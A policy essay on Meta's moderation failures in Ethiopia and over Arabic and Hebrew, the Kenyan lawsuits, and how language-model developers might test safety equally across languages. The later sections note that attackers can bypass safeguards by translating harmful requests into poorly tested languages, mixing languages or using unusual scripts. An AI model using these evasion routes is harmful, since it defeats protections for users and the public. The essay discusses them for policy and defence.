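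*The Court Finally Said the Word* (Amos, 2026) reports that on November 19, 2026, the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, and ordered it to pay compensation. The court put the number of Rohingya civilians killed at about 10,000. It also found that decades of discrimination and hate speech had contributed to the genocidal acts, according to LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026). In a social media post, Staschen (2026) counts 37 mentions of Facebook in the judgment and quotes a finding that the military spread hatred of the Rohingya through its network on the platform. Meta was not a party, since the court hears cases only between states. The judgment may help Rohingya claimants argue that the posts mattered, but Section 230 remains an obstacle.

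## Facebook in Ethiopia, with the contrast of Arabic and Hebrew

Two years after Facebook admitted its failures in Myanmar, civil war broke out in Ethiopia between the federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which ran the northern region of Tigray. The war killed thousands of people and displaced millions in its first year, according to Culliford (2022). Ethiopian media carried little news from the conflict areas, so people turned to Facebook, where some users spread ethnic hatred and called for killings. Facebook had reason to expect this, because it had the example of Myanmar and people inside and outside the company had warned it about Ethiopia.

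### What Facebook knew before and during the war

Nearly a year before the war, David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, urged social media companies to set up regular contact with Ethiopian officials and civic groups, and a fast way for those groups to report dangerous posts. The opinion article *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes this and several later warnings. In mid-2020, the murder of Hachalu Hundessa, a popular Oromo singer, led to riots in which at least 150 people died. Facebook translated its rules into Amharic and Oromo only after the riots, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

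In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave American regulators and Congress internal documents that revealed more about the company's own view. *How Facebook in Ethiopia became a place to fuel violence*, a summary of CNN's reporting, says Facebook ranked Ethiopia in its highest priority tier for countries at risk of conflict. Platformer's *The tier list* dates that rating to 2020, while the Council on Foreign Relations says Facebook designated Ethiopia "at risk" only in 2021, after the war had begun.

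Platformer reports that Facebook had no misinformation classifier for Ethiopia, Pakistan or Myanmar, although it rated all three at the highest risk. Accounts of its hate-speech detection in Ethiopia conflict. Digital Watch's *The consequences of Meta's multilingual content moderation strategies* says that Ethiopia had no hate-speech classifier at the end of 2021. That date is almost certainly too late, because an Amharic classifier flagged a post in July 2021, and in November Meta's *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* (2021) said that the company could detect hate speech in both Amharic and Oromo. The documents probably describe an earlier period.

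The best-known figure from the documents, reported by the *Wall Street Journal*, is that only 13% of the 3.2 million hours Facebook spent working on misinformation in 2020 went to countries other than the United States. More than 90% of users live in those countries, so, taken at face value, the figure means Facebook did at least 60 times as much work per American user as per user elsewhere. Facebook replied that the figure covered one programme among many. It also counts countries rather than languages and leaves out hate speech, so the time spent on Amharic can't be worked out from it, but it is consistent with the other evidence about the company's priorities.

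Poor language coverage was only part of the problem, because somebody at Facebook had evidently understood some posts well enough to map who was behind them. According to JURIST's *African newspaper 'The Continent' reports Facebook failed to contain hate speech* (2021), employees had identified a network aligned with the Fano, a militia in the Amhara region, and knew which accounts were central to it. Facebook's data showed the network coordinating calls for violence, recruiting and raising funds.

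The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021) gives three reasons why Facebook still did so little: overstretched local staff, a preference for growth over safety that hurt emerging markets most, and a culture that favoured half-measures. Gathimba claims more specifically that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing posts because removal could reduce engagement. If so, hiring more Amharic speakers would have helped Facebook find more of the hateful posts but would not have made it more willing to remove them.

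Facebook answered that it had added reviewers and improved its tools over the previous two years. By November 2021 it could review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, the four most widely spoken of Ethiopia's roughly 100 languages. It called these efforts "industry-leading" and said it had acted on more than 92,000 pieces of content there between May and October 2021. Like the Myanmar figures, this number does not show how much Facebook missed.

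### When reviewers could read the post

The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, published its first detailed look at the Ethiopian system, *Alleged crimes in Raya Kobo*, in December 2021. The decision concerns an Amharic post from late July, whose author claimed that Tigrayan civilians were helping the TPLF rape women and loot homes in the town of Raya Kobo. Nearly 5,000 people saw the post in about a day, and some commenters called for revenge.

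Meta's classifier gave the post a low score, far below the threshold for automatic removal. A human reviewer saw it because Meta regularly sampled Amharic posts with high and low scores to improve the classifier, and because the system predicted that this one would get many views. The reviewer removed it as hate speech. When the user appealed, a second Amharic-speaking reviewer upheld the removal. After the Board chose the case, Meta decided that both reviewers had been wrong and restored the post.

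The Board ruled that the reviewers had reached the right result under the wrong rule. It thought the post broke Facebook's separate ban on unverifiable rumours that could contribute to imminent violence. Nobody could check the claim because communications in the region were down. The reviewers may have had the same worry, but Meta told the Board that reviewers record no reason beyond the general rule they apply.

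Meta also confirmed that Ethiopia's place in its highest risk tier had no effect on the classifier or on its decision in this case. It had opened a special operations centre for Ethiopia's elections in June 2021 and another in September, but each closed in the month it opened.

In a later case, reviewers made the opposite error. The Oversight Board found that two Amharic-speaking reviewers had left up a post that told government forces to surrender or die. A temporary operations centre sent the post to experts, and Meta removed it two days later. Reviewers clearly need to read the language, but they also need to know the conflict and have rules that fit it.

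A study of posts on X, formerly Twitter, gives some idea of how hard moderation is. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social media platforms failed to adequately moderate genocidal content during Tigray war* reports that seven experts, fluent between them in Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English, spent four months on a labelling study of 340 posts from the war, which is more time than a moderator in Nairobi had.

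The Oversight Board recommended that Meta commission an independent assessment of its role in Ethiopia, including whether its language capabilities were adequate, and publish it in full. Meta replied that it already did such work. According to the Board's *Hotel in Ethiopia* (2024), Meta had published nothing by 2024 to show that it had carried out the recommendation. By contrast, Facebook had commissioned and released an outside assessment for Myanmar.

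### Fourteen advertisements in Amharic

In 2022, the campaign group Global Witness, the legal nonprofit Foxglove and the researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen directly tested Facebook's detection of Amharic hate speech. For *'Now is the time to kill'*, they took 12 of the worst examples posted on Facebook, four each attacking the Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayans. Some called outright for people to be killed or starved. The team submitted them as advertisements with a future publication date, so it could see whether Facebook approved them and delete them before anyone saw them.

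Facebook approved all 12 examples. When Global Witness told the company, a spokesperson agreed that they broke the rules. A week later the team submitted two more, and Facebook approved both within hours.

The result is hard to put down to luck, although there were only 14 advertisements. If Facebook had been catching even a fifth of such advertisements, the chance of missing all 14 would have been about 4%. The examples were also easy to identify, since people had already reported all 12 to Facebook and the company had removed seven of them when they appeared as ordinary posts.

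It is less clear what the test measured. Each advertisement was an image of text on a plain background, so the system first had to recognise Amharic letters in a picture, and it may have failed at that step. Global Witness argues that detection must be worse for ordinary posts, since Facebook claims to hold advertisements to a stricter standard. But readers can report ordinary posts, as they had already done with these examples. Meta similarly replied that it can review advertisements again once they are live. The test is good evidence that the check before publication was useless for this kind of advertisement. It doesn't give a detection rate for posts, and it can't show a gap between languages because it included no harmless advertisements or English versions for comparison.

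### The killing of Meareg Amare and the suit in Kenya

In October 2021, Facebook users began posting attacks on Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University in the Amhara region. They claimed he had links with the TPLF and called him a snake. His department and home address also appeared online, according to an interview with his son Abrham in *Facebook Posts 'Led To My Dad's Murder'* (Goldberg, 2026). Some commenters complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged people to act quickly. On November 3, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead.

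Abrham Meareg says that he reported posts about his father and that Facebook failed to take them down. In December 2022, he sued Meta in Kenya with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group, and Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian who works for Amnesty International and faced false accusations on Facebook. They want Meta to stop promoting hateful posts and to employ enough moderators who speak the right languages. They also want two funds for victims, one for harm from ordinary posts and one for harm from sponsored posts. The funds would total £1.8 billion, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025).

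Amnesty International published a report on Meta and northern Ethiopia in October 2023. It concluded that the company had contributed to abuses against Tigrayans, partly through the way its algorithms promoted posts, and called on Meta to compensate victims. The argument is much the same as in Amnesty's Myanmar report. Amnesty has a stake in the Kenyan case, since it employs one of the claimants and has joined the proceedings in their support. Global Witness has joined too, and Foxglove, its partner in the advertising test, helps to run the suit. Much of the public case against Meta in Ethiopia therefore comes from organisations that are also fighting it in court, though this does not make their evidence wrong.

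Meta asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that it is an American company with no employees in Kenya, that the events took place in Ethiopia, and that its terms of service require disputes to be heard in California courts. Moving the case to California could well have ended it, because the Rohingya claimants lost under a law that applies there.

On April 3, 2025, the High Court of Kenya ruled in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025) that a Kenyan court can hear the claim, which concerns decisions that moderators in Kenya may have made or failed to make, with effects on human rights elsewhere. The judge also referred the case to a bench of at least three judges, who will consider, among other questions, whether Meta's algorithms treat some regions worse than others by design. The court did not decide whether Meta did anything wrong, or whether the men who killed Meareg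 Amare had seen the posts.

Meta's lawyers sought leave to appeal, according to Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025). Nearly four years after the claimants filed the suit, it has not gone to trial. Meta opposed letting the claimants add new evidence, and the court scheduled a hearing on the question for November 12, 2026. Gathimba notes that the truce that ended the war in November 2022 has collapsed.

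### The Nairobi moderators

The court's jurisdiction rests on an office in Nairobi where Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Staff there reviewed posts from Ethiopia, including those in Amharic, and from much of the rest of sub-Saharan Africa. Nothias reports in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that more than 200 people lost their jobs when the operation closed in 2023. For comparison, Facebook had 99 reviewers for Burmese alone by the end of 2018.

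The work was badly paid and often gruesome. Moderators told the Associated Press that they earned 60,000 shillings ($414) a month for watching horrific content eight hours a day, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Moderators who know a conflict's languages may also know its victims. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes one moderator who recognised friends in the material within weeks of starting.

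These conditions have led to several more suits against Meta and Sama:

| Suit | Claimants | Filed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working conditions | Daniel Motaung, a former moderator | May 2022 | Joined with the next suit; no trial yet |
| Dismissals | 187 former moderators | March 2023 | Court has ordered witnesses to appear; no trial yet |
| Trauma and exploitation | 30 former moderators | August 2026 | New claim for 3.6 billion shillings |

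The dismissed moderators believe they lost their jobs for trying to form a union and complaining about their treatment. They also say that Majorel, which took over the work, followed Meta's instructions not to hire them. Sama gave economic reasons for its withdrawal, according to DW's *Kenya*, and has called Motaung's allegations inaccurate. Meta says it never employed the moderators, but a Kenyan judge provisionally found that Meta was their "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. Mediation failed in 2023, and in September 2024 an appeal court allowed both cases to continue.

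In April 2026, the labour court ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to face cross-examination on her sworn statement that the company had no part in hiring or dismissing moderators (Capital FM, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, has since called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, 2026).

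The dispute matters to users because a new contractor that hires none of the experienced staff has to find and train people for every language again. Majorel took over when Ethiopia's truce was only months old. Nobody has published figures on whether more hateful posts stayed up after the change.

### Too many removals in Arabic, too few in Hebrew

Meta's mistakes in Africa include removing content it should have left up. In December 2025 the Oversight Board overturned Meta's removal of a comment on Kenyan politics that contained the word "tugeges", which Meta had wrongly classed as a slur, according to the Board's *The Most Important Thing Was to Show That Systems Within Platforms Actually Work*. The largest documented case of this kind concerns Arabic.

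In May 2021, fighting between Israel and Hamas led to a surge of posts in Arabic and Hebrew, and many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. On the Oversight Board's advice, Meta commissioned a review from BSR, the consultancy that had assessed its role in Myanmar. BSR's *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022) found that Meta wrongly removed more posts per user in Arabic than in Hebrew, and left up more harmful posts in Hebrew than in Arabic. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew.

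BSR found no intentional bias, but it found several ways the system disadvantaged Arabic speakers. Meta bans praise of organisations on the American government's terrorism lists. These include Hamas, which also governed Gaza, so Palestinians discussing local politics were far more likely than Israelis to risk breaking this rule. In an error that affected a huge number of posts, a contractor copied terms from an American sanctions list that included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, and Instagram then hid search results for the hashtag of the Al-Aqsa mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

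Dialects caused many smaller errors. Arabic speakers from Morocco, Iraq and Gaza share a written standard, but on social media they often write as they speak, with different words and idioms. Meta's system did not reliably send posts to reviewers who knew the dialect. A reviewer who only half understands an angry post may mistake a curse or a lament for a threat and remove the post. The user then gets a strike, and after enough strikes the platform restricts the account or shows its posts to fewer people.

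Misrouted reviews can also make the classifier less accurate, because it is trained on reviewers' decisions and then repeats their mistakes on far more posts. BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic for this reason, and because the dialect is less common in the training data.

Even a fairly small drop in accuracy can have a large effect, since most posts are harmless. In this invented example, people write a million posts in each of two dialects, and 10,000 in each are hateful:

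| | Share of hateful posts caught | Share of harmless posts flagged | Correct removals | Wrongful removals | Wrongful share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect A | 80% | 0.2% | 8,000 | 1,980 | 20% |
| Dialect B | 60% | 2% | 6,000 | 19,800 | 77% |

In dialect B, the classifier leaves 4,000 hateful posts up and takes down almost 20,000 harmless ones. Speakers could reasonably prefer no automatic removal. The classifier might still be worth having if it only flagged posts for people to check, which is how the Raya Kobo post reached a reviewer. But checking 25,800 flagged posts would require many reviewers who know the dialect.

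The problem in both Ethiopia and the Palestinian territories is accuracy in one language or dialect, although the two cases seem to call for opposite remedies. A platform that responds to criticism of its Amharic moderation by switching on an inaccurate classifier could silence people trying to warn others about an attack. The Oversight Board raised this risk in the Raya Kobo case when it noted that true reports of atrocities can save lives.

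Meta said in its response to BSR that it had since launched a Hebrew classifier. But after war began in Gaza in October 2023, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta was not using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data. The newspaper also reported that, for the Palestinian territories, Meta had lowered the certainty required to hide a comment from 80% to 25%. The lower threshold would have led Meta to wrongly hide more comments by the people whom BSR had found to suffer most from wrongful removals.

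### Meta's changes since 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced it would end its American fact-checking programme, loosen its rules on hateful speech and make fewer mistaken removals. Mark Zuckerberg presented this as a way to reduce censorship. The company said its automated systems would focus on illegal and severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, it would generally wait for a user's report. It would also require more certainty before removing a post.

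Waiting for reports probably matters more outside English than fact-checking, which got most of the attention. According to Digital Watch, Ethiopians were the least likely in the world to finish a Facebook report once they had started it. A system that depends on reports will tend to miss the most in places like Ethiopia and Myanmar, unless the reporting tools have improved a great deal. The announcement contained no promises about any particular language.

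Arabic speakers might benefit from the higher standard of certainty. But Meta still scans automatically for terrorism violations, and the rule on terrorist organisations was one of the main sources of problems in 2021. The change could therefore spare Palestinians some removals for hostile speech, but not removals under the terrorism rule. Meta has not published error rates by language or dialect that would show whether this has happened.

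In April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 more job cuts in Nairobi after losing another contract with Meta, as Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports. Sama had stopped moderating content three years earlier, so these cuts probably did not remove more moderators.

Zuckerberg has also promised to work with President Trump against foreign governments he accuses of censoring American companies. In *African workers are taking on Meta and the world should pay attention*, a lawyer for the Nairobi moderators objects that Meta is applying an American idea of free speech to countries with their own constitutions. Kenya's constitution, for example, does not protect incitement to violence or hate speech. If the Ethiopian case reaches trial, the judges will have to decide what that exclusion requires of Meta, whose rules are now looser than when the claimants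 sued.

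## What an equitable rollout would require

The claimants in Kenya want Meta to employ enough moderators who speak the right languages, but a court that agreed with them would still have to decide how many are enough. Developers of language models face a similar problem, because "equal protection" across languages can mean at least four things, and a developer can provide one without the others.

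### Four standards that conflict

| Standard | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Equal testing | Use the same number of test requests for each type of harm in every language, and write and grade them with the same care |
| Equal error rates | Keep the harmful-answer rate within a set margin, say 1 point, between any two languages, and do the same for over-refusal |
| Minimum floor | Keep the harmful-answer rate below one limit and over-refusal below another in every language, though some languages may do better |
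| No launch before testing | Offer the model in a language only after completing a test of a set size in that language |

A developer could satisfy equal testing by testing a model, finding that it fails 40% of the time in some language, and releasing it anyway. The no-launch rule has the same weakness unless it includes a pass mark. Equal error rates are a stricter requirement, but a developer could meet it by making the model worse in English. The floor avoids that problem but allows some inequality. For example, if the limit is 1%, a model with a harmful-answer rate of 0.1% in English and 0.9% in Hausa passes.

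Two hypothetical languages show how the standards conflict. Language A has 200 million speakers and a harmful-answer rate of 2%. Language B has 1 million speakers and a rate of 40%. Suppose each speaker sends one harmful request a year, and the developer has the resources to either halve the rate in A or cut the rate in B to 2%, but not both.

| | Harmful answers to speakers per year | Risk per harmful request in B | Success rate in an attacker's best language |
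|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4,400,000 | 40% | 40% |
| Halve the rate in A | 2,400,000 | 40% | 40% |
| Bring B down to 2% | 4,020,000 | 2% | 2% |

To protect as many users as possible, the developer should work on A, where it would prevent 2 million harmful answers instead of 380,000. To stop misuse, it should work on B, because an attacker can translate a request into whichever language works best. Working on B is also fairer to individuals, because its speakers are 20 times as likely to get a harmful answer to a harmful request.

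Oddly, none of the four standards requires the developer to work on A. Equal error rates and a floor of 5% would both mean spending the money on B. Equal testing would measure both languages but wouldn't determine which one to improve. The no-launch rule would prevent a launch in B until somebody had tested it, and A could stay at 2%.

The type of harm is probably the best guide to which languages to prioritise. One useful answer about a biological weapon could do more damage than thousands of insults, so for weapons the language with the weakest safeguards matters most, however few people speak it. For bad advice about self-harm or medicines, the number of people who receive it matters more. A 40% harmful-answer rate in language B may still overstate the danger from misuse, since many of the answers could be too vague or garbled to help an attacker.

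To equalise error rates, the developer may also have to improve the model's grasp of the weaker language. If the model is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in language B than in language A, no change of threshold can match both of A's error rates.

### The cost of showing that a model is safe

Suppose a model's true harmful-answer rate is p. The chance that it answers n independent harmful requests without a single failure is:

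(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 tests is just under 5%. About 300 tests with no failures are therefore enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, has 12 types of harm. Testing each type separately in 100 languages takes 300 × 12 × 100 = 360,000 judgements by people who know the language well.

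Other versions of the test cost more or less:

| What the test has to show in 100 languages | Judgements |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers below 1% for each of 12 types of harm | 360,000 |
| The same, and over-refusal below 1% for each type | 720,000 |
| Both, with two people grading every answer | 1,440,000 |
| Harmful answers below 5% for each type | 70,800 |
| Harmful answers below 1% for all types together | 30,000 |

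The last version takes few resources because it uses only 25 requests for each type of harm. A model that failed on 12% of requests about fraud and on nothing else would have an overall failure rate of 1%, so the overall rate could be low despite a serious weakness.

The estimate of 360,000 tests is optimistic because it assumes no failures. A single failure among the 300 tests for one combination of language and harm raises the number needed for that combination to 473. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the standard requires, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 tests, and a less than 3% chance of no failures across all 12 types of harm in one language. Conversely, if the true failure rate were exactly 1% for all 1,200 combinations, about 59 of them would still pass by chance.

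The cost is modest. If each judgement takes two minutes and labour costs $20 an hour, the 360,000 judgements would take 12,000 hours and cost $240,000, and the version with 1.44 million would cost $960,000. The 3,600 judgements for a single language would take one person about three weeks. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) puts the cost of developing a leading model at more than $100 million and cites a projection of $1 billion by 2027.

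These sums leave out the work of writing 3,600 requests in each language and of grading new answers for every model the developer releases. Long conversations and records of an agent's actions also take far more than two minutes to read. The Frontier Model Forum points out that people who design and grade tests on weapons and hacking need expertise in, for example, chemistry or biology, as well as fluency in the language. Few people have both that expertise and fluency in Igbo or Lao, and training more would take time even with a larger budget.

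Model judges are much cheaper than human graders. Kanepajs and colleagues collected 24,000 answers from five models in the EU's 24 official languages for an estimated $134.54, or about half a cent each. They used GPT-4o mini as the judge but did not compare its labels with human ones. Model judges can be unreliable, and one missed more than half of the unacceptable Japanese answers in the joint exercise led by Singapore. The Forum recommends checking a judge separately for each language before relying on it. A developer could then have people grade a sample and use the judge for the rest, but only in languages where the judge mostly agrees with the human graders.

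### What companies have promised and what the law requires

Leading developers endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at a summit in the city on February 19, 2026. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian developers as endorsers. It does not list xAI or any Chinese company.

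The companies promised to publish data on how people use AI and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultures, as Nolan reports in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Companies and governments are to develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise together for this testing, with "flexibility" in tools and methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Neither account mentions a number of languages, an acceptable error rate or a deadline for the testing, though the usage data is due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

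Both commitments are voluntary. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the promise on languages a massive step forward but warns that it could become a box-checking exercise.

By early December 2026, no signatory appears to have published a report on its progress with multilingual testing. The Asia Group expected companies to report through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process framework, a voluntary template described in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). That template may not help much, because Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026), of the Brookings Institution, found that its flexibility made the first round of company reports hard to compare.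 The OECD was preparing a new version in March.

Some related work has gone ahead, though little of it clearly results from the commitments. MLCommons presented early findings on Asian languages at the summit. It is developing more than 7,000 text-and-image pairs, checked by native speakers, in Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean, Japanese and other languages (*AILuminate Multimodal*). It aims to cover at least six regions and 11 regional dialects, with some examples translated from English and others written in the dialects (*The Performance and Representation Gap*, 2026). Anthropic announced evaluations with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, three organisations in India, but the main safety tests in its September system card covered the same seven languages as those in February. In *Building Momentum*, the nonprofit Partnership on AI pledged to track what companies have done about the commitments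 made at each summit.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of July 2026 is more specific about how to divide the work. It concerns tests for weapons and hacking risks, and suggests three tiers of languages:

| Tier | Coverage | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full testing capability | High-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of dangerous groups, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources |
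| 2 | Basic testing capability | Additional languages |
| 3 | A minimum safety floor and some research funding | Low-resource languages |

The Forum adds that tests of jailbreaking should cover more languages than this, since attackers can use a language that few customers speak. This is a sensible response to the conflict between A and B. But the choice of languages for the top tier depends partly on available resources, which favours languages that already have good tests. The brief is non-binding guidance, and it doesn't name the languages in each tier or say how high the floor should be. The brief also advises developers to report results by language instead of combining them in one score. Two months later Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, combined its seven languages in the main results for single requests.

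The European Union's Digital Services Act is binding, but it was written for platforms such as Facebook. Article 42, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA*, requires very large platforms to report at least every six months how many people moderate content for EU users in each official EU language, and what qualifications, linguistic expertise and training those moderators have. Platforms must also report indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy for each language. The companies used different formats at first, and published the first harmonised reports in February 2026, according to the European Commission.

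A similar law in Myanmar would have required Facebook to disclose in 2015 how few of its reviewers could read Burmese. But the European law covers only the EU's official languages, so companies don't have to report how many moderators they have for Burmese or Amharic, or even for Arabic and Turkish, which millions of people in the EU speak. It also sets no minimum number of moderators, so a platform could comply by reporting just one for Maltese.

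On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Act and gave OpenAI until the end of November to comply, as Stanciuc reports in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). OpenAI must assess and reduce risks, undergo independent audits, give researchers data and publish reports. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists these duties and describes them as applying to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. A harmful answer written without a web search may therefore fall outside them.

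The duty to report by language probably doesn't apply to ChatGPT. The relevant paragraph of Article 42 of the Digital Services Act names only platforms, although DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) describes the duty as covering search engines too. OpenAI could still include results by language in its risk assessment, and an auditor could ask for them. The public may have to wait to see them, because the Act lets a company publish its assessment up to three months after it receives the audit report.

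Kanepajs and colleagues proposed requiring developers of the most capable language models to report how well their models work in each of the 24 official EU languages, and how vulnerable the models are to jailbreaking in all languages. Only 2.2 million EU residents have a low-resource official language as their first mother tongue, compared with 326.9 million for high-resource languages other than English, so a rule based on the number of speakers could easily neglect the smaller group. Limiting the jailbreaking reports to official languages would leave out most of the languages an attacker could try.

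Their proposal contains no pass mark, because they thought there was no authoritative benchmark to base one on. They expected that publication would encourage competition and that stricter rules would follow, as happened with carbon emissions. They also argue that unequal safety could violate Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which bans discrimination based on language. This argument is weaker against a private company, since the Charter is addressed to EU institutions and to member states applying EU law.

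Their own test gives some support for reporting results separately for each model. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 gave harmful answers more often in lower-resource languages, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B showed no clear relationship. Over-refusal did not clearly depend on resource level in any of the five. A regulator that assumed every model had the same gap would have been wrong about most of these.

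In Africa, Azime and colleagues have tried to decide where testing should begin. Their report of October 2026 sorts languages by the amount of web text, the quality of machine translation, the number of speakers and whether a country where people speak the language has a national AI policy:

| Category | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Hausa, Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba, Zulu |
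| Mostly ready | 10 | Oromo, Twi, Xhosa, Tumbuka |
| Emerging | 33 | Tigrinya, Wolof, Fon, Lingala |
| Foundational support needed | All other African languages | Tigré, Wolaytta |

"Ready" means that a language can be included in a safety benchmark, not that models are safe in it. Yoruba is rated fully ready, although several of the largest safety gaps are in Yoruba. The list is a reasonable place for researchers to start, but a poor guide to need. Tigrinya is only "emerging", even though many people caught up in the Ethiopian war speak it. Tumbuka is "mostly ready", yet UbuntuGuard dropped it because machine translation barely worked. Azime and colleagues recommend that governments provide grants and that universities build the tests, but no government has to follow this advice. They found that only 12 of Africa's 54 countries had a national AI policy at the time.

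### Withholding a model from untested languages

A ban on launching in untested languages would give developers a reason to pay for tests, because they couldn't earn anything from a language until they had tested the model in it. Governments already require tests before a medicine can be sold. Users can't easily protect themselves, since a person who asks about a dangerous dose in Khmer has no way of knowing that the model is less reliable in Khmer than in English. Facebook's history in Myanmar shows what can happen when a company gains millions of users before it hires people who can read their language.

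A ban would hurt the same people. Suppose each of the million speakers of B asks 100 harmless questions a year and gets a good answer to 70% of them. A ban in B would prevent 400,000 harmful answers and remove 70 million useful ones, or 175 useful answers lost for every harmful one prevented. If the model could answer only 4% of the questions well, the ratio would be 10 to 1, so access is worth least in the languages the model handles worst. Bilingual speakers could switch to English or French, so people who speak only B would lose the most.

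A ban might also be permanent for small languages. The test costs as much for a language with 1 million speakers as for one with 200 million, so the cost per speaker is 200 times as high. A developer that expects little revenue from a small language would leave the ban in place unless someone else paid for the test.

The practical objection is that models already answer in languages their developers don't support. A list of supported languages usually describes what the developer has tested or promises to maintain. GPT-4, for example, could answer harmful requests in Zulu without anyone having to enable the language. Kanepajs and colleagues knew of no case up to 2024 in which a developer had blocked a language entirely, though developers had restricted image generation and singing.

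To enforce a ban, the developer would need software that identifies the language of each message. Suppose this software catches every message in B but mistakes 0.5% of the messages in A for B, and speakers of both languages write equally often. For every million messages from speakers of B, it would also block a million from speakers of A. Short messages and closely related languages would make such mistakes more common, and messages that mix languages would be hard to classify.

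Attackers could get around the ban more easily than ordinary users. The Frontier Model Forum lists mixed languages and unusual scripts among the known ways to avoid filters, and anyone with an open model can run it without a filter. The ban could therefore exclude speakers of B while leaving much of the risk of misuse.

These objections are strong for a general chatbot but much weaker for a product with a particular purpose. A health ministry controls the launch, so it can withhold a Tagalog chatbot until Tagalog-speaking health workers have tested it on the questions patients ask. Patients can still use the existing service in the meantime. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of reproductive health in the Philippines, where a general test of Tagalog would miss the social barriers that affect these questions. Olofsson (2026), in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*,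 notes that governments are moving from trials of AI to using it in public services, so these decisions are becoming more common.

A developer could let a general chatbot keep answering in an untested language but switch off tools that send messages or payments, where a mistake does immediate harm. It could also avoid advertising the model to speakers of that language and warn them that it has not been tested in their language. The warning would have to be written in that language and checked by someone who can read it. These measures would limit the damage without removing access, though they would not make the answers safer. They seem better than a complete ban or the present practice of saying nothing.

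### Control over data, and who should pay

Every standard except a permanent ban depends on people who supply text, write test questions and grade answers. Olofsson argues that adding data to training sets is not the same as including communities. A company can pay Hausa speakers for 20,000 labelled sentences without letting them decide what counts as harmful or telling them what it found.

Azime and colleagues want communities to take charge of collecting and verifying text in their languages. The Partnership on AI similarly asks who owns the data and who controls how companies and governments use AI locally. These questions matter especially for safety data, because a government could use labelled examples of "extremist" posts in Tigrinya to find its critics as easily as a company could use them to protect users. If the people who supply the examples keep some control over the licence,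 they can at least try to forbid the data's use against critics.

Bhatia and colleagues complain that technology companies consult outside experts only sporadically and often as an afterthought. They want local experts to help design and run tests, and companies to publish the results and report back on what they improved. Their best example is Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed with community health workers in India. The workers knew which terms people use for their symptoms and how long an answer people want.

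Community control of datasets can conflict with making them openly available. Kanepajs and colleagues regard open datasets as public goods, since one developer's use doesn't reduce what is available to others. Companies therefore have too little reason to pay for them, which is an argument for public funding. But once a dataset is open, its contributors can't control who uses it. Publishing a test also lets developers train on the questions, and a good score then means little. Kanepajs and colleagues kept their own translations of harmful requests private, partly because they feared someone would train a model on them.

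A reasonable compromise is to publish most training data, under terms the contributors accept, and to keep the test questions with an independent body in the region. Even this would be difficult for questions about weapons, because the Frontier Model Forum warns that export controls can restrict who may see them. A Nigerian chemist might therefore need legal clearance to grade answers in her native Hausa.

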